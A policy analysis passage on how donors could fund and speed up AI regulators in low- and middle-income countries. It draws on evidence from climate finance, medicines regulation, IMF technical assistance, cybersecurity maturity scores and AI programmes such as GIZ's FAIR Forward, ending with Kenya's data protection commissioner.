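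Task length doubles every 4.2 months. The median delay of 172 days, or about 5.7 months, is long enough for 1.3 doublings, which makes tasks about 2.5 times as long. The table shows the same calculation for longer delays.

| Wait | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to first payment, 2017 median | 172 days | 1.3 | 2.5 times |
| The same, plus five and a half months to find a consultant | 339 days | 2.7 | 6 times |
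| Application to first payment, 2015 median | 422 days | 3.3 | 10 times |

If the best models could complete one-hour tasks when the authority applied, they would manage tasks of about two and a half hours when the money arrived and six hours when the consultant started.

The calculation combines the processing times of one climate programme with a trend in AI that may not continue. METR also warned in May that its current test tasks cannot reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours. Above all, a regulator's job does not get harder in proportion to the length of the software tasks a model can complete. A lender may use the same scoring system for years, and the regulator will still need the power to inspect it.

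The speed at which AI changes matters most when an application commits the authority to a particular model, test or supplier. By the time the consultant arrives, the lender may have replaced the chatbot that the authority planned to test. A better application would describe the skills and legal access the authority needs and leave the choice of tests until the work begins. The funder would have to agree to this, because under the Readiness programme's rules a large change of plan can require another request and another wait.

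### Ways to shorten the wait

An advance is the simplest remedy. The fund could send a modest sum on approval, before the full contract is ready, to pay for advertising vacancies and setting up accounts. The World Bank already offers governments project preparation advances, which they can spend before the main loan starts. The Readiness programme usually paid the largest instalment first, and it held back the last, often about $50,000, until the final report and audit. Recipients therefore did not have to finance most of the work themselves, but they still had to wait for the first instalment. An advance would cut that wait only if it had its own, much shorter contract.

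Standing rosters of experts would help with the other long delay. A funder could check qualifications, conflicts of interest and daily rates once, then let regulators choose an expert within days. But the Readiness programme already relies on consultants to help countries with applications, and there are too few consultants. A roster of AI testers could also run short, particularly for African languages, unless the funder paid people to stay available.

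The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, placed climate finance advisers inside governments, much as a good roster would. A 2021 evaluation, summarised by the GCF Independent Evaluation Unit, found that the advisers helped countries find money and write proposals. Its evidence on lasting capacity was inconclusive, partly because local offices had too few staff to learn from the advisers and nobody had planned the handover properly. Rosters may therefore speed up support without building lasting capacity.

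Small grants with a light review look promising, because a $50,000 grant does not justify the same scrutiny as a $3 million one. Suppose a funder gives 40 regulators $50,000 each and a tenth of the grants are completely wasted, a loss of $200,000. Thorough reviews at $10,000 per application would cost $400,000, twice as much as the waste they might prevent. These figures are invented, but a funder could substitute its own. The Democratic Republic of the Congo chose to request a smaller grant when it asked for $1.4 million of the $3 million available for adaptation planning, and it kept the option of applying for more later.

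Lighter procedures have worked less well at the Green Climate Fund. In 2017 it began piloting a Simplified Approval Process for smaller climate projects with little environmental risk. Its evaluators concluded in 2020 that the pilot had done little to simplify or speed up approval, partly because reviewers applied much the same criteria as to ordinary projects. The pilot covered climate investments, not Readiness grants, but a shorter form would probably save little time for those grants too if reviewers still asked for everything it left out.

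The most ambitious remedy is to borrow against future pledges, as Gavi's vaccine bonds do. If donors promised $20 million a year for ten years and investors wanted 4 per cent interest, the pledges would be worth about $162 million today. The other $38 million would go to investors as interest. In practice the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which issues the vaccine bonds, borrows less than its pledges are worth, to protect investors in case donors pay late.

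This suits vaccines, because a child vaccinated this year is protected sooner and may also protect others. A regulator could use early money similarly, for a testing laboratory or a set of Hausa test questions. But it also has to pay salaries every year, and a fund that spent ten years of pledges in the first two would leave the regulator's staff unpaid later. Bonds also shorten only the wait for donors' money. Much of the delay in the Readiness programme came after the fund had committed the money, and bonds would not have made anyone review an application or sign a contract faster.

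### The risk of moving too fast

The delays are partly due to funders trying to prevent waste. In 2017, the Green Climate Fund's integrity office warned of collusion, fraudulent accounting and money laundering as the Fund's money passed through more hands. Reviews can improve plans as well as catch fraud. In the 2018 survey, 76 per cent of national authorities agreed that the reviewers' comments had helped improve their applications.

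Funding that arrives quickly may also bring support the regulator didn't ask for. Organisations with staff and ready-made proposals can apply first, while a new regulator is still working out what it needs. By 2023, four international organisations, including UNDP, had more than $285 million of the Readiness programme's funding, over half of the total. The evaluators found that where a national authority lacked capacity and a clear strategy, the organisation running the grant often took the lead and followed its own strategy. An AI regulator could quickly receive a strategy document it didn't want.

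These are good reasons to check applications, but not to do nearly all the checking before the work starts. The 2023 evaluators found that the fund had no regular way to assess the quality of the work during a grant. It would make sense for the fund to move some of its checking to that stage by deciding quickly on a small first grant, visiting after a few months, and giving a larger grant only if the work was going well.

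A funder could avoid funding unwanted help by requiring a short letter from the regulator itself, not only from its ministry, that explains the problem and names the official who would supervise the work. If the regulator had nobody to name, the funder would know before spending anything that an adviser would probably end up doing the job alone.

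## What aid to other regulators has achieved

Donors helped medicines regulators, bank supervisors and cybersecurity agencies long before anyone planned an AI regulator. Some of those agencies now do good work, while others have a law and an office but do very little. Evaluators can rarely say how much aid contributed to either outcome, because they almost never compare an agency that got help with a similar one that didn't.

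### Institutions that only look right

The best-known explanation for the failures is isomorphic mimicry, the copying of an institution's form without its function. The term comes from biology, where an edible butterfly may survive because it looks like a species that birds avoid. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, apply it to government agencies and describe how the copying can happen without anyone being dishonest.

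Every agency has to convince ministers, funders and the public that it deserves its budget. It can do this by showing results, which takes years and makes enemies, or by resembling agencies abroad that people already trust. Adopting a new organisation chart or a law based on international best practice is much quicker, and foreign experts will vouch for it. If funders reward resemblance as generously as results, managers gain nothing by trying a local solution that might fail, and junior staff learn that it is safer to follow the procedure than to solve the problem.

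Because the agency now looks modern, governments and donors give it the workload of a mature one. The researchers call this "premature load bearing". The work exceeds what the staff can do, and the agency loses political support before it has learned the job. The usual responses are a better policy, more training, a separate unit for the donor's own project, or a bigger budget. These sound sensible but can leave the agency no more capable. In related work, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock argue that continued money and approval without better results also weaken the pressure to improve.

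An AI regulator could easily follow the same path. Suppose a parliament copies the EU's AI Act and makes a data protection authority with six staff responsible for every high-risk system in the country. The authority would probably spend its first years collecting forms from companies, and its funder could report hundreds of registered systems.

Pritchett and his co-authors support the theory with three examples, including schools in India and courts in the Solomon Islands. In India, researchers visiting rural schools in 1996 found 48 per cent of teachers absent. A national programme that began in 2001 paid for buildings, more teachers and training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission built a modern courthouse that was used twice in its first year, while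 800 cases waited.

Mozambique is the most useful case for a regulator because donors had scored how it managed public money. It scored higher than every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius, but it averaged a B on the items that measured laws and procedures and a C on those that measured practice. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

The researchers also calculated how long weak states would take to catch up with Singapore. They assumed that each country had started from nothing at independence and would keep improving at its average pace since then. Myanmar, for example, had gained 1.5 points in 60 years on a scale from 1 to 10, so the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. The 15 weakest countries would need 672 years on average.

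These numbers illustrate how slow progress has been but are weak evidence for the theory. They vary widely with the index used, and the estimates for Haiti range from 583 to 4,080 years. They also don't show why a country is slow, and war or poverty could explain it as well as copying could. The three cases come from countries familiar to the researchers, who did not set out to find copied institutions that had succeeded.

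### When copying works

Philipp Krause of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, replied in *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013) that governments copy one another all the time, often with good results. In the late nineteenth century, Japan modelled its postal system on Britain's, its police on France's and its army on Prussia's. Chile borrowed international ideas when it reformed its budget in the late 1990s, and Mexico then learned from Chile. Governments seldom know exactly why a foreign institution works, so copying it and then adjusting it can be a reasonable way to start.

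Krause also argues that insincere copying can make sense for a government, since writing a strategy document that brings debt relief or cheaper loans is easier than raising taxes. He thinks the real harm comes when a government is too fragmented to act as one, and foreign advisers plan and carry out a reform that nobody inside it has chosen. He calls this "institutional ventriloquism". A study of eight post-conflict countries found that seven had tried to introduce multi-year budgets, often while officials were still struggling to make the annual budget credible, and that only one had succeeded.

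Krause's examples of success are selective too. Japan, Sweden and Chile had capable administrations before they copied anything, so they don't show how often an institution that exists only on paper starts to work in a weak state. Still, Pritchett and his co-authors accept that copying suits problems with a universal technical solution, such as vaccines, and Krause accepts that a template fails if nobody adapts it. Before paying for an AI law, a funder could ask the regulator which parts of the foreign model it rejected and why, since a regulator that can't answer probably didn't write the draft.

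### Medicines regulators

Aid to medicines regulators has the strongest record, and their work comes closest to having one technical solution that works in every country. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses these regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool, which has more than 250 indicators covering tasks such as approving products, inspecting factories, testing samples, overseeing clinical trials and monitoring side effects.

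The agency first scores itself. A team of outside experts led by WHO then visits, reads the files and decides whether the evidence supports the scores. The gaps go into a development plan, which WHO and donors can help to carry out before the team returns. An agency at maturity level 1 has some parts of a regulatory system, and one at level 2 performs part of the essential work. At level 3 the system is stable and works well, and at level 4 it is advanced and keeps improving.

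Tanzania was the first African country to reach level 3, in 2018, fifteen years after it created its food and drugs authority. At least eight more followed, including Ghana in 2020, Nigeria in 2022, and Rwanda and Senegal in 2024. South Africa's level 3 rating, also from 2022, covers only vaccines. In Asia, WHO announced in 2021 that Viet Nam had reached level 3 for vaccines. Rwanda reached level 3 about six years after the law that created its agency, much faster than Tanzania, though it could learn from neighbours that had already done so.

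WHO provided assessors and advice. The African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative, which began in 2009, used money from the Gates Foundation, the British government and others to pay for common application forms, joint training and joint inspections. Because this support arrived together, nobody can say how much of Tanzania's progress came from the benchmarking, the training or the Tanzanian government's own budget.

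Harmonised review has the more specific purpose of shortening the wait for medicines. Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues (2016), in *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, estimated that a new product typically reached final approval in sub-Saharan Africa four to seven years after a company first submitted it to a regulator in a rich country. Several of the researchers worked for the Gates Foundation, which was funding harmonisation at the time.

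The East African Community, a regional bloc, launched a joint procedure for registering medicines in 2012. A company sends the same file to the participating agencies, whose experts review it together and recommend approval or refusal. The scheme's organisers have reported that this cut registration from about two years to about one, sometimes less. However, the recommendation isn't binding. The company must still apply to each country where it wants to sell, and national decisions have often been slow. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began a similar scheme in 2013 without a treaty, which suggests that agencies can share work before their governments have merged any laws.

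WHO also lets national agencies use its reviews. Under its collaborative procedure, an agency receives WHO's confidential assessment of a product that WHO has approved, and aims to decide within 90 days. The agency can still refuse the product, but it doesn't have to repeat the chemical assessment.

This evidence is better than self-assessment because outsiders check the scores, but it has gaps. WHO advises agencies on how to improve and then leads the team that judges whether they have. The agencies that volunteer are probably the keenest to improve, and the evidence of faster approvals comes from comparisons over time with no control group. A rating also covers only the products it was given for. WHO judged India's vaccine regulation functional in 2017, but five years later it issued an alert about four contaminated Indian cough syrups potentially linked to the deaths of 66 children in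 The Gambia.

### Bank supervisors and central banks

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) advises central banks, bank supervisors and tax offices, mostly for free. By 2020 this work cost about $400 million a year, a third of the IMF's administrative budget, and outside donors covered 55 per cent of the cost. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Assessment of IMF Capacity Development, 2012–2020*, published in 2022, is one of the most thorough studies of such help. It draws on 19 country case studies, interviews, internal documents and surveys of every member country.

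Each project's own manager rates its planned outcomes and broader objectives from 1 (not achieved) to 4 (fully achieved). Among completed projects with ratings, managers judged that 55 per cent of outcomes and 62 per cent of objectives were largely or fully achieved. The average project scored 2.50 for its outcomes, halfway between "partially" and "largely" achieved.

The evaluators describe several weaknesses in the ratings in a background paper. Managers can change or delete an outcome during a project. Projects in the database started with about 11 outcomes on average, but completed projects had only 7 rated outcomes. Only 47 of 174 completed projects had at least one rated objective. Only one of the recipient-agency officials the evaluators interviewed remembered being asked about the ratings, although most survey respondents said they had been involved in assessing projects. Some interviewees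 said that projects with high outcome scores had not succeeded overall.

The evaluators defend the lack of comparison groups by arguing that the IMF would have to find two very similar countries and deliberately withhold help from one, and that the results would arrive too late to be useful. This is a fair objection to a full experiment. But demand for the IMF's help exceeds supply, so some agencies have to wait anyway, and evaluators could compare them with agencies helped earlier. The comparison would be imperfect, because the IMF chooses who goes first, but donors would learn more from it than from managers' opinions of their own projects.

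The evaluators also calculated average scores by field for 160 completed projects. The table shows those closest to a regulator's work.

| Field | Projects | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and fiscal law reform | 11 | 3.13 |
| Central bank operations | 11 | 2.91 |
| Financial supervision and regulation | 14 | 2.31 |
| Analysis of risks to the whole financial system | 10 | 1.97 |
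| Financial crisis management | 9 | 1.50 |
| All projects | 160 | 2.50 |

Law reform scored much better than supervision, as the theory of copied institutions would predict. Supervisors have to go into banks and find out what they are hiding, which is harder than drafting a law. The difference could also reflect easier targets for law projects, and a few bad ones could shift an average based on 14 projects. Still, a donor that judged its support for AI regulators mainly by the laws drafted would probably overestimate how well that support was working.

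Recipients' views were far more positive than the ratings. In countries that had received substantial help, 93 per cent of respondents agreed that projects achieved their short-term objectives, and 90 per cent that the effect on institutions had lasted. These answers are weak evidence about results, despite the IMF's excellent technical reputation, because the respondents had received the help free and might want more.

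### Who wanted the reform

The evaluators considered the case studies the most useful evidence. During their IMF loan programmes, Georgia and Sri Lanka both received a lot of advice and followed the recommendations. The loan conditions made them look equally committed, but when the loans ended, Georgia continued its reforms while Sri Lanka reversed those it had never really wanted.

Commitment to reform can also vary within one country. Georgia kept economic reforms that its authorities had been eager for, but its parliament abolished the office of the data protection inspector, who had ruled against government bodies. A government might keep or abolish an AI regulator, depending on whom the regulator investigated first.

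Lack of political support is less of a problem for technical tasks. In Albania, work on monetary and financial policy made progress because officials wanted it, while political interference held back reform of public finances. In Indonesia, inconsistent commitment hampered advice on financial supervision. The same may apply to AI regulators, since few politicians would object to a better complaints database but some would object to an audit of police facial recognition.

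Staff turnover can undo a reform even when officials support it. Much of the capacity the IMF helped build in Moldova disappeared over time, partly because nobody had dealt with pay and staff retention across the public sector. The IMF then had to provide the same help again. The Green Climate Fund's evaluators found the same problem with training.

Some of these difficulties were within the IMF's control. It did not require agencies to approve a project's terms of reference or say how they would work with the experts. When the IMF made its advice a condition of a loan, officials sometimes became less cooperative, and 57 per cent of surveyed recipients thought that linking advice to loans risked an undesirable expansion of conditions. Limited ratings data suggest that resident advisers and regional centres improve results. Keeping the same experts involved helped in the case studies.

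The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Key Findings* notes that some recipients wanted more follow-up after projects ended, and that the IMF doesn't systematically assess the projects' longer-term effects. Outsiders can't easily assess them either, because in the 19 countries studied the IMF had published an average of only 5.4 per cent of its technical reports. The office's *The IMF and Capacity Development* judged the support overall to have been "relevant, valued, and broadly effective". The evidence is firmest for "valued", while "effective" depends heavily on the managers' ratings and on cases in which only some outcomes lasted.

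### What training leaves behind

The IMF and the World Bank have spent heavily on courses for officials, and donors now offer such courses to AI regulators too. The IMF surveys participants at the end of a course, tests them before and after it, and asks them and their supervisors months later whether it affected their work. It doesn't measure whether participants' agencies perform better, which the evaluators say would be too expensive and difficult.

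*Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, found that most participants had learned something, but that the training had improved their organisation's capacity only about half the time. Courses often failed because they didn't match what the organisation needed, or because participants lacked the support or resources to use what they had learned when they returned to work. The evaluation could not show how the same organisations would have done without the courses, so some of those that improved may have done so anyway.

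Another of the group's evaluations, *Public Sector Reform* (2008), found that countries borrowing for reform usually improved their financial management and tax administration but not their civil service. This matters for AI regulators because a testing laboratory is of little use if civil service rules prevent the regulator from hiring or keeping testers. Together with the IMF's ratings, these evaluations suggest that a funder should expect roughly half of its ordinary training and advice to improve how an agency works, and perhaps less where the agency has to confront powerful companies.

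### National cybersecurity scores

The most widely used assessment of a digital institution is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, developed at Oxford, which researchers and their partners have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries. It covers policy, culture, education, law, and standards and technology, and rates each element at one of five stages from "start-up" to "dynamic". Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, and base the scores on whether participants agree that each capacity exists.

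Maturity assessments are a cheap way to find out whether a country has a strategy, a law or a response team, but they don't show whether any of these help the public. Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, point out that a country can score well on public awareness because it ran a campaign, even if few people understood it. They checked 15 published country reports, and 12 clearly described channels for reporting problems that people rarely used, could not reach or found confusing. In The Gambia, the regulator had a hotline that workshop participants did not consider the right channel.

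Even in Switzerland, a wealthy country with a high score, users could struggle to work out which authority to contact. None of the reports examined who in a household controlled a connected device and who was only recorded by it.

Kosovo is the only place in the sample with two reports, from 2015 and 2019. Its typical stage rose between them from "start-up" or "formative" to "formative" or "established", but the 2019 report still described its data protection authority's resources as insufficient for the authority's mandate. The comparison does not show what foreign aid contributed.

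Albayaydh and Flechais have conducted such assessments themselves, so they know the method well and have some interest in improving it. Their paper is a preprint, and their most detailed fieldwork comes from Jordan. They chose the 15 reports deliberately from more than 20, used AI for a first round of coding and checked the results themselves, without an independent second coder. Their central criticism is still persuasive because it follows from who is invited to the workshops, which leaves out people who have never heard of the regulator.

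Scores of countries' readiness for AI already have the same problem. A study that Albayaydh and Flechais cite compared seven such indexes and found average correlations of only 33 to 47 per cent. A funder that used one index to choose countries or judge their progress could reach quite different conclusions with another.

### How far the record applies to AI

Medicines agencies improved partly because they could rely on settled science. A laboratory can measure whether a tablet contains the stated dose, and the result will be the same in Kigali and Geneva. Regulators also share detailed standards for clinical trials and factories. A small agency can therefore do good work by checking and using other people's results.

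AI regulators have much less to rely on. A test abroad may show how a model performs in English, but a lender's chatbot may behave differently in Hausa, and the lender can replace the model the week after the test. No international standard defines how large a gap in performance between two languages counts as discrimination. The main certifiable AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI systems, so a certified lender could still have an unfair chatbot.

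Shared standards aren't enough to make aid to regulators succeed, as bank supervision shows. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, first published common principles for supervising banks in 1997, yet the IMF's bank supervision projects scored below average. A supervisor has to judge whether a bank is taking too much risk, and the bank may have powerful allies. An AI regulator would often have to make similar judgments with weaker standards to rely on.

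| | Medicines | Banks | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of results from abroad | High, because the product is the same | Partial, because local loans and risks differ | Low to partial, because language, data and versions differ |
| Shared standards | Detailed | Common principles that leave much to judgement | Few for the behaviour of a particular system |
| Who brings the evidence | The company, to get its product approved | The bank, in regular reports | Often nobody, until there is a complaint or an inspection |

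Licensing rules may matter as much as the science. A drug company must submit evidence to the regulator and wait for approval before it can sell legally. Without a similar rule, a data protection authority first has to find out that a lender uses a chatbot, then ask for the evidence and possibly go to court to get it. A donor can pay for the same laboratory at both agencies, but only the medicines regulator can count on receiving something to test.

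Supporters of early investment could argue that early medicines regulators also had to develop their own standards. National agencies had existed for decades before regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States formed a body in 1990 to align their requirements. AI regulators could likewise develop common tests through their own cases, and waiting for the science to settle would leave people unprotected. This is a good argument for starting now, but it gives little reason to expect an AI regulator to progress as fast as Rwanda's medicines agency, which could adopt standards that others had spent years developing.

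Parts of the medicines model would transfer fairly well to AI. If a lender used the same chatbot in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, the three data protection authorities could examine it together, share the cost of Swahili testers and each make their own decision. They would need laws that let them exchange confidential files, and judging by East Africa's experience with medicines, the national decisions could still take a long time. Joint examination would suit diagnostic AI even better, because a medicines agency may already have the power to inspect it as a medical device.

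WHO's practice of checking an agency's files would also be worth copying. A benchmark for AI regulators that counted laws and strategies would have the same weakness as the cybersecurity scores. A random check of closed complaints, like the one that would suit a payment schedule, would be a better basis and would not require agreement on the science of testing AI. An agency that handles complaints well under a modest law should score higher than one with an excellent law and no cases.

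The experience of medicines regulators also suggests how long donors may need to stay. Even Rwanda, which had existing standards to adopt and experienced neighbours, took about six years to reach WHO maturity level 3, and Tanzania took fifteen. The UN wants its proposed Global Fund for AI to spend its first money over two to four years.

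## What AI programmes have achieved so far

Programmes that help governments regulate AI are much newer than the aid that built up medicines regulators, and their results are harder to judge. Funders mostly report outputs, such as people trained and strategies published. They report much less on whether a regulator gained powers, staff or a budget, and even less on whether it went on to inspect anyone.

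| Kind of result | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Officials finish a course, or a ministry publishes a strategy | Plentiful, mostly from funders themselves |
| Institutional change | A regulator gets a new power, ten more staff or its own budget | A few named offices, rarely with staff numbers or budgets |
| Use | A regulator tests a chatbot, or a company obeys its order | Scattered cases, with little sign that AI programmes led to them |

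### What Germany's programme reports

FAIR Forward has a longer record than most AI programmes. The German agency GIZ ran it from 2019 to 2026 in Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. Its three strands were policy, open data and technical skills. Dubey, Salvi and colleagues (2026) report in *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* that the programme trained more than 256,000 people and supported national AI strategies in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda. They worked on the programme themselves, and GIZ published the figures without independent verification.

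Online courses seem to account for almost all of the training, with 254,127 learners, about 99 per cent of the total, studying subjects from programming to AI for policymakers. The total doesn't show how many of them worked for a regulator. In Indonesia, GIZ and its partners also trained 23 policymakers over three months. GIZ credits that course with the creation of an AI task force, which has since helped to draft policies. This is a small result, but it is closer to institutional change than online enrolments are.

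Dubey and colleagues also count more than 165 million people who stand to benefit from better government frameworks. This is roughly the combined population of Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa, so it includes all residents, even those no regulator has helped. South Africa's national AI policy was still a draft when the figure appeared in May 2026.

The programme's targets help to explain this kind of reporting. For its policy work, GIZ planned to hold 24 events, produce six position papers and introduce an AI policy framework into national debate in three countries. To measure wider success, it aimed for 52 of 70 decision-makers to confirm that new policies reflected concerns such as data protection and ethical standards. GIZ could have met all these targets without any regulator gaining new powers or opening a case.

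FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned* (2026) concludes that carrying out a policy matters more than writing one, and that it takes money, skills, new institutions, political will and years of support. In one country, the data protection office trained its staff while the government was still drafting the policy, so that they would be ready when it took effect. Another government founded an agency to carry out part of its AI strategy, which took longer, but FAIR Forward's staff think it led to stronger implementation. *Lessons Learned* doesn't name either country, so outsiders can't check what either body has done since.

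Rwanda is the clearest named example of what AI programmes have achieved. GIZ provided expertise for its National AI Policy and helped set up a Responsible AI Office, which coordinates and oversees how the policy is carried out. Most AI programmes have less to show. But overseeing a government policy is different from overseeing companies, and Dubey and colleagues do not give the office's staff, budget or legal powers.

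### The claim that graduates implemented national strategies

The most impressive result claimed in the field appears in the UN's 2025 proposal for the Global Fund for AI. In a box on the value of non-financial support, the UN describes a five-module GIZ course for officials and says that "over 87 per cent of graduates have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". It treats this as proof that technical assistance works, but the box does not give a source, the countries, the dates or the number of graduates.

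The claim is also hard to interpret, because individual officials do not implement national strategies. An official can draft a chapter or advise a minister, but carrying out a strategy takes a cabinet, a finance ministry and several agencies. The figure may describe graduates whose governments published a strategy. Suppose 40 officials take a course. Thirty-five come from three countries that publish strategies within 18 months, and the other five come from five different countries that do not. The success rate would be 87.5 per cent among graduates but 37.5 per cent among countries. Neither rate would show that the course had made a difference, since the three governments might have nearly finished their drafts before anyone enrolled.

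The source of the figure is unclear. GIZ's *Handbook for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Training for Policymakers* (2024) accompanied a course in Indonesia, but the UN does not say whether the figure refers to that course. Even if it does, all the Indonesian officials would share one national strategy. Dubey and colleagues do not include the figure in the summary of results they published ten months after the UN report, which is odd because it would have been one of GIZ's greatest successes. No independent evaluation of the course has come to light.

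GIZ's own experience makes 18 months look unlikely. According to FAIR Forward, several countries needed three to four years to write, discuss and adopt an AI strategy, and could begin to carry it out only afterwards. The timing of adoption depended mostly on outside events. GIZ planned a two-year network for African and Asian policymakers, but found that the most useful exchanges came after three to five years. A strategy might still follow soon after a course if officials took the course late in the process, when most of the work was already done.

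GIZ has been more open about another course, a bootcamp that taught AI skills to women and minority groups. BMZ Digital's *New skill unlocked* reports that 117 of the course's 180 graduates (65 per cent) completed a survey and gave interviews. If 94 of those 117 had reported a benefit, the share among all graduates could be anywhere from 52 to 87 per cent, depending on the 63 who did not answer. Readers can calculate this range because they know how many people graduated and how many replied. Funders should not rely on the 87 per cent figure for the officials' course until somebody publishes the same numbers for it.

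### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023, helps governments assess how prepared they are to apply the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. National experts answer a long questionnaire on law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. Some answers are statistics and others are judgements, such as whether existing laws offer enough protection. The experts also consult officials, companies and civil society. The resulting country report makes recommendations and does not rank countries.

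UNESCO has spoken of more than 50 countries taking part, but they are at different stages and fewer have finished. Donors including the European Commission and Japan have helped fund the work. The country reports may be useful to regulators, but producing them does not show that governments followed the recommendations, and independent follow-up is hard to find.

UNESCO could do much of this follow-up cheaply. Two years after each report, it could record which recommendations the government had carried out, rejected or ignored. This would show whether the recommended changes had happened, though not whether the assessment had caused them.

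South Africa has developed its own assessment with help from GIZ. It uses an international maturity scale but focuses on South African conditions rather than comparisons between countries. Officials see the first result as a baseline, which will be useful only if someone repeats the assessment. Without rankings, the government has less reason to make its answers look good, but funders can't easily compare its progress with other countries'.

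### Written frameworks and real activity

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether governments act on their AI policies. Researchers in 135 countries and territories answered up to 382 questions each about laws, policies and government activity between November 2023 and September 2025. Reviewers then checked the answers. The index covers 17 policy topics, including transparency, children's rights and public procurement. For each topic, the researchers looked for a written framework, such as a law or strategy, and then for evidence that the government had acted to implement it.

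There was evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South. A case is one topic in one country. If a country's strategy covers transparency, procurement and children's rights, but its government has acted only on transparency, it has implemented one case out of three.

Even this measure is generous, because a single workshop can count as implementation. The table shows how many countries had at least one activity of each kind to accompany an AI framework. A framework was in force in 104 countries.

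| Activity | Countries |
|---|---|
| Training courses and workshops | 70 |
| Independent oversight bodies | 28 |
| Standards or certification | 23 |
| Monitoring and evaluation systems | 22 |
| Advisory processes involving several groups | 16 |

About two-thirds of the 104 countries had run training, but only about a quarter had an independent oversight body. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, blames this gap on funders, including his own field. He argues that they have preferred courses and meetings because these are easier to measure and less contentious than institutions that challenge governments and companies.

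The index also shows that little of the recent growth in AI policy gives regulators something to enforce. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the average number of topics that frameworks in the Global South covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7. But only 22 per cent of cases there involved binding rules, compared with 58 per cent in the Global North. Adams and colleagues counted 76 cases in which protection became enforceable between the two editions. The EU's AI Act accounted for 51 of them, and only nine were in the Global South.

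Some laws are useful exceptions because, unlike a list of principles, they create work for a regulator. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and lets people ask for a human to intervene. The Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 Digital Code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court.

The overall scores are less useful to a funder than these counts, because 30 per cent of each score comes from wider conditions, such as the rule of law and whether people can afford a device. A country's score could therefore rise without any change in how it regulates AI. The global average is roughly 35 out of 100, with 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South.

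The gap between policy and action may also be smaller than it looks, because the index uses only public evidence. A regulator that investigates in confidence, or has no one to update its website, may appear inactive. But the index's Global South group includes wealthy states such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia, so the figures for low- and middle-income countries alone may be worse.

Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British government paid for most of the index through their AI for Development programme. The index's publisher is also a partner of FAIR Forward. These ties are less worrying because the findings don't flatter donors. The more serious limitation is that the index doesn't record which countries received aid, so it can't show whether aid helped.

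### Systems that nobody has to check

A country can have an AI strategy, trained officials and even an AI institute without giving anyone a duty to check the systems its government already uses. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the safety institutes in the international network do not fill this gap, because their mandates exclude systems already in use. Other bodies do some of this work in richer countries, but according to the paper, most of the Global South has no such bodies.

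That last claim goes too far. Data protection authorities in Kenya and Senegal have acted against biometric systems without needing an AI safety institute. The narrower point is convincing, though. A donor that helps a country set up a safety institute should not assume that the institute will be able to inspect a welfare algorithm.

Oversight budgets can also be tiny compared with spending on AI itself. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, with less than half of 1 per cent, or at most $21 million, for oversight and governance.

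One of the unpublished audits that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe shows what a regulator with the right mandate could find. A Latin American government used a model to estimate which children were at risk, and it issued alerts for the 5 per cent with the highest scores. The model scored 0.94 on a common measure of how well a system ranks people, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But it actually predicted whether the authorities would separate a child from their family, which happened to only about 3 in every 1,000 children. The alerts identified 73 per cent of those children.

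In a group of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated from their families. The system would flag 5,000 children, including about 219 of those 300. Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged children would be separated from their families, though some of the others might still need help. The auditors recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate instead of relying on the 0.94. They also found that the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data.

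The auditors could only recommend that the ministry fix these problems, whereas a regulator could have ordered it to. They could also only make recommendations to the 13 projects they assessed with GIZ. They suggested practical fixes for each project, such as including more women in the data for a Ugandan coffee tool, but teams that made the changes gained no certificate or advantage in winning contracts. FAIR Forward's staff found that assessments worked much better when they started before the team built the system, because some design choices could not be corrected later.

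### Kenya from strategy to regulator

Kenya is a good place to check whether aid has led to a strategy and then to a working regulator. It has received German support, and its data protection commissioner has already stopped a major project.

| Date | Event | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | The first data protection commissioner takes office under a 2019 law | Institutional change |
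| 2023 | Consultations with GIZ's support lead to a guide for people who build and use AI | Output |
| 2023 | The commissioner suspends Worldcoin's iris scans | Use |
| 2023 | A bill proposes a society for robotics and AI | Proposed institutional change |
| April 2025 | The government launches its National AI Strategy, after the same series of consultations | Output |
| May 2025 | The High Court orders Worldcoin's operators to delete the biometric data they had collected | Use |

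The regulator and its best-known decision on new technology both came before the AI strategy. The commissioner relied on a general data protection law, and Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society organisation, brought the court case. Aid may have helped indirectly, since GIZ lists the commissioner's office among its partners. But the only specific support for the office that Dubey and colleagues describe is a chatbot, which may help people find information but does not help the office inspect companies.

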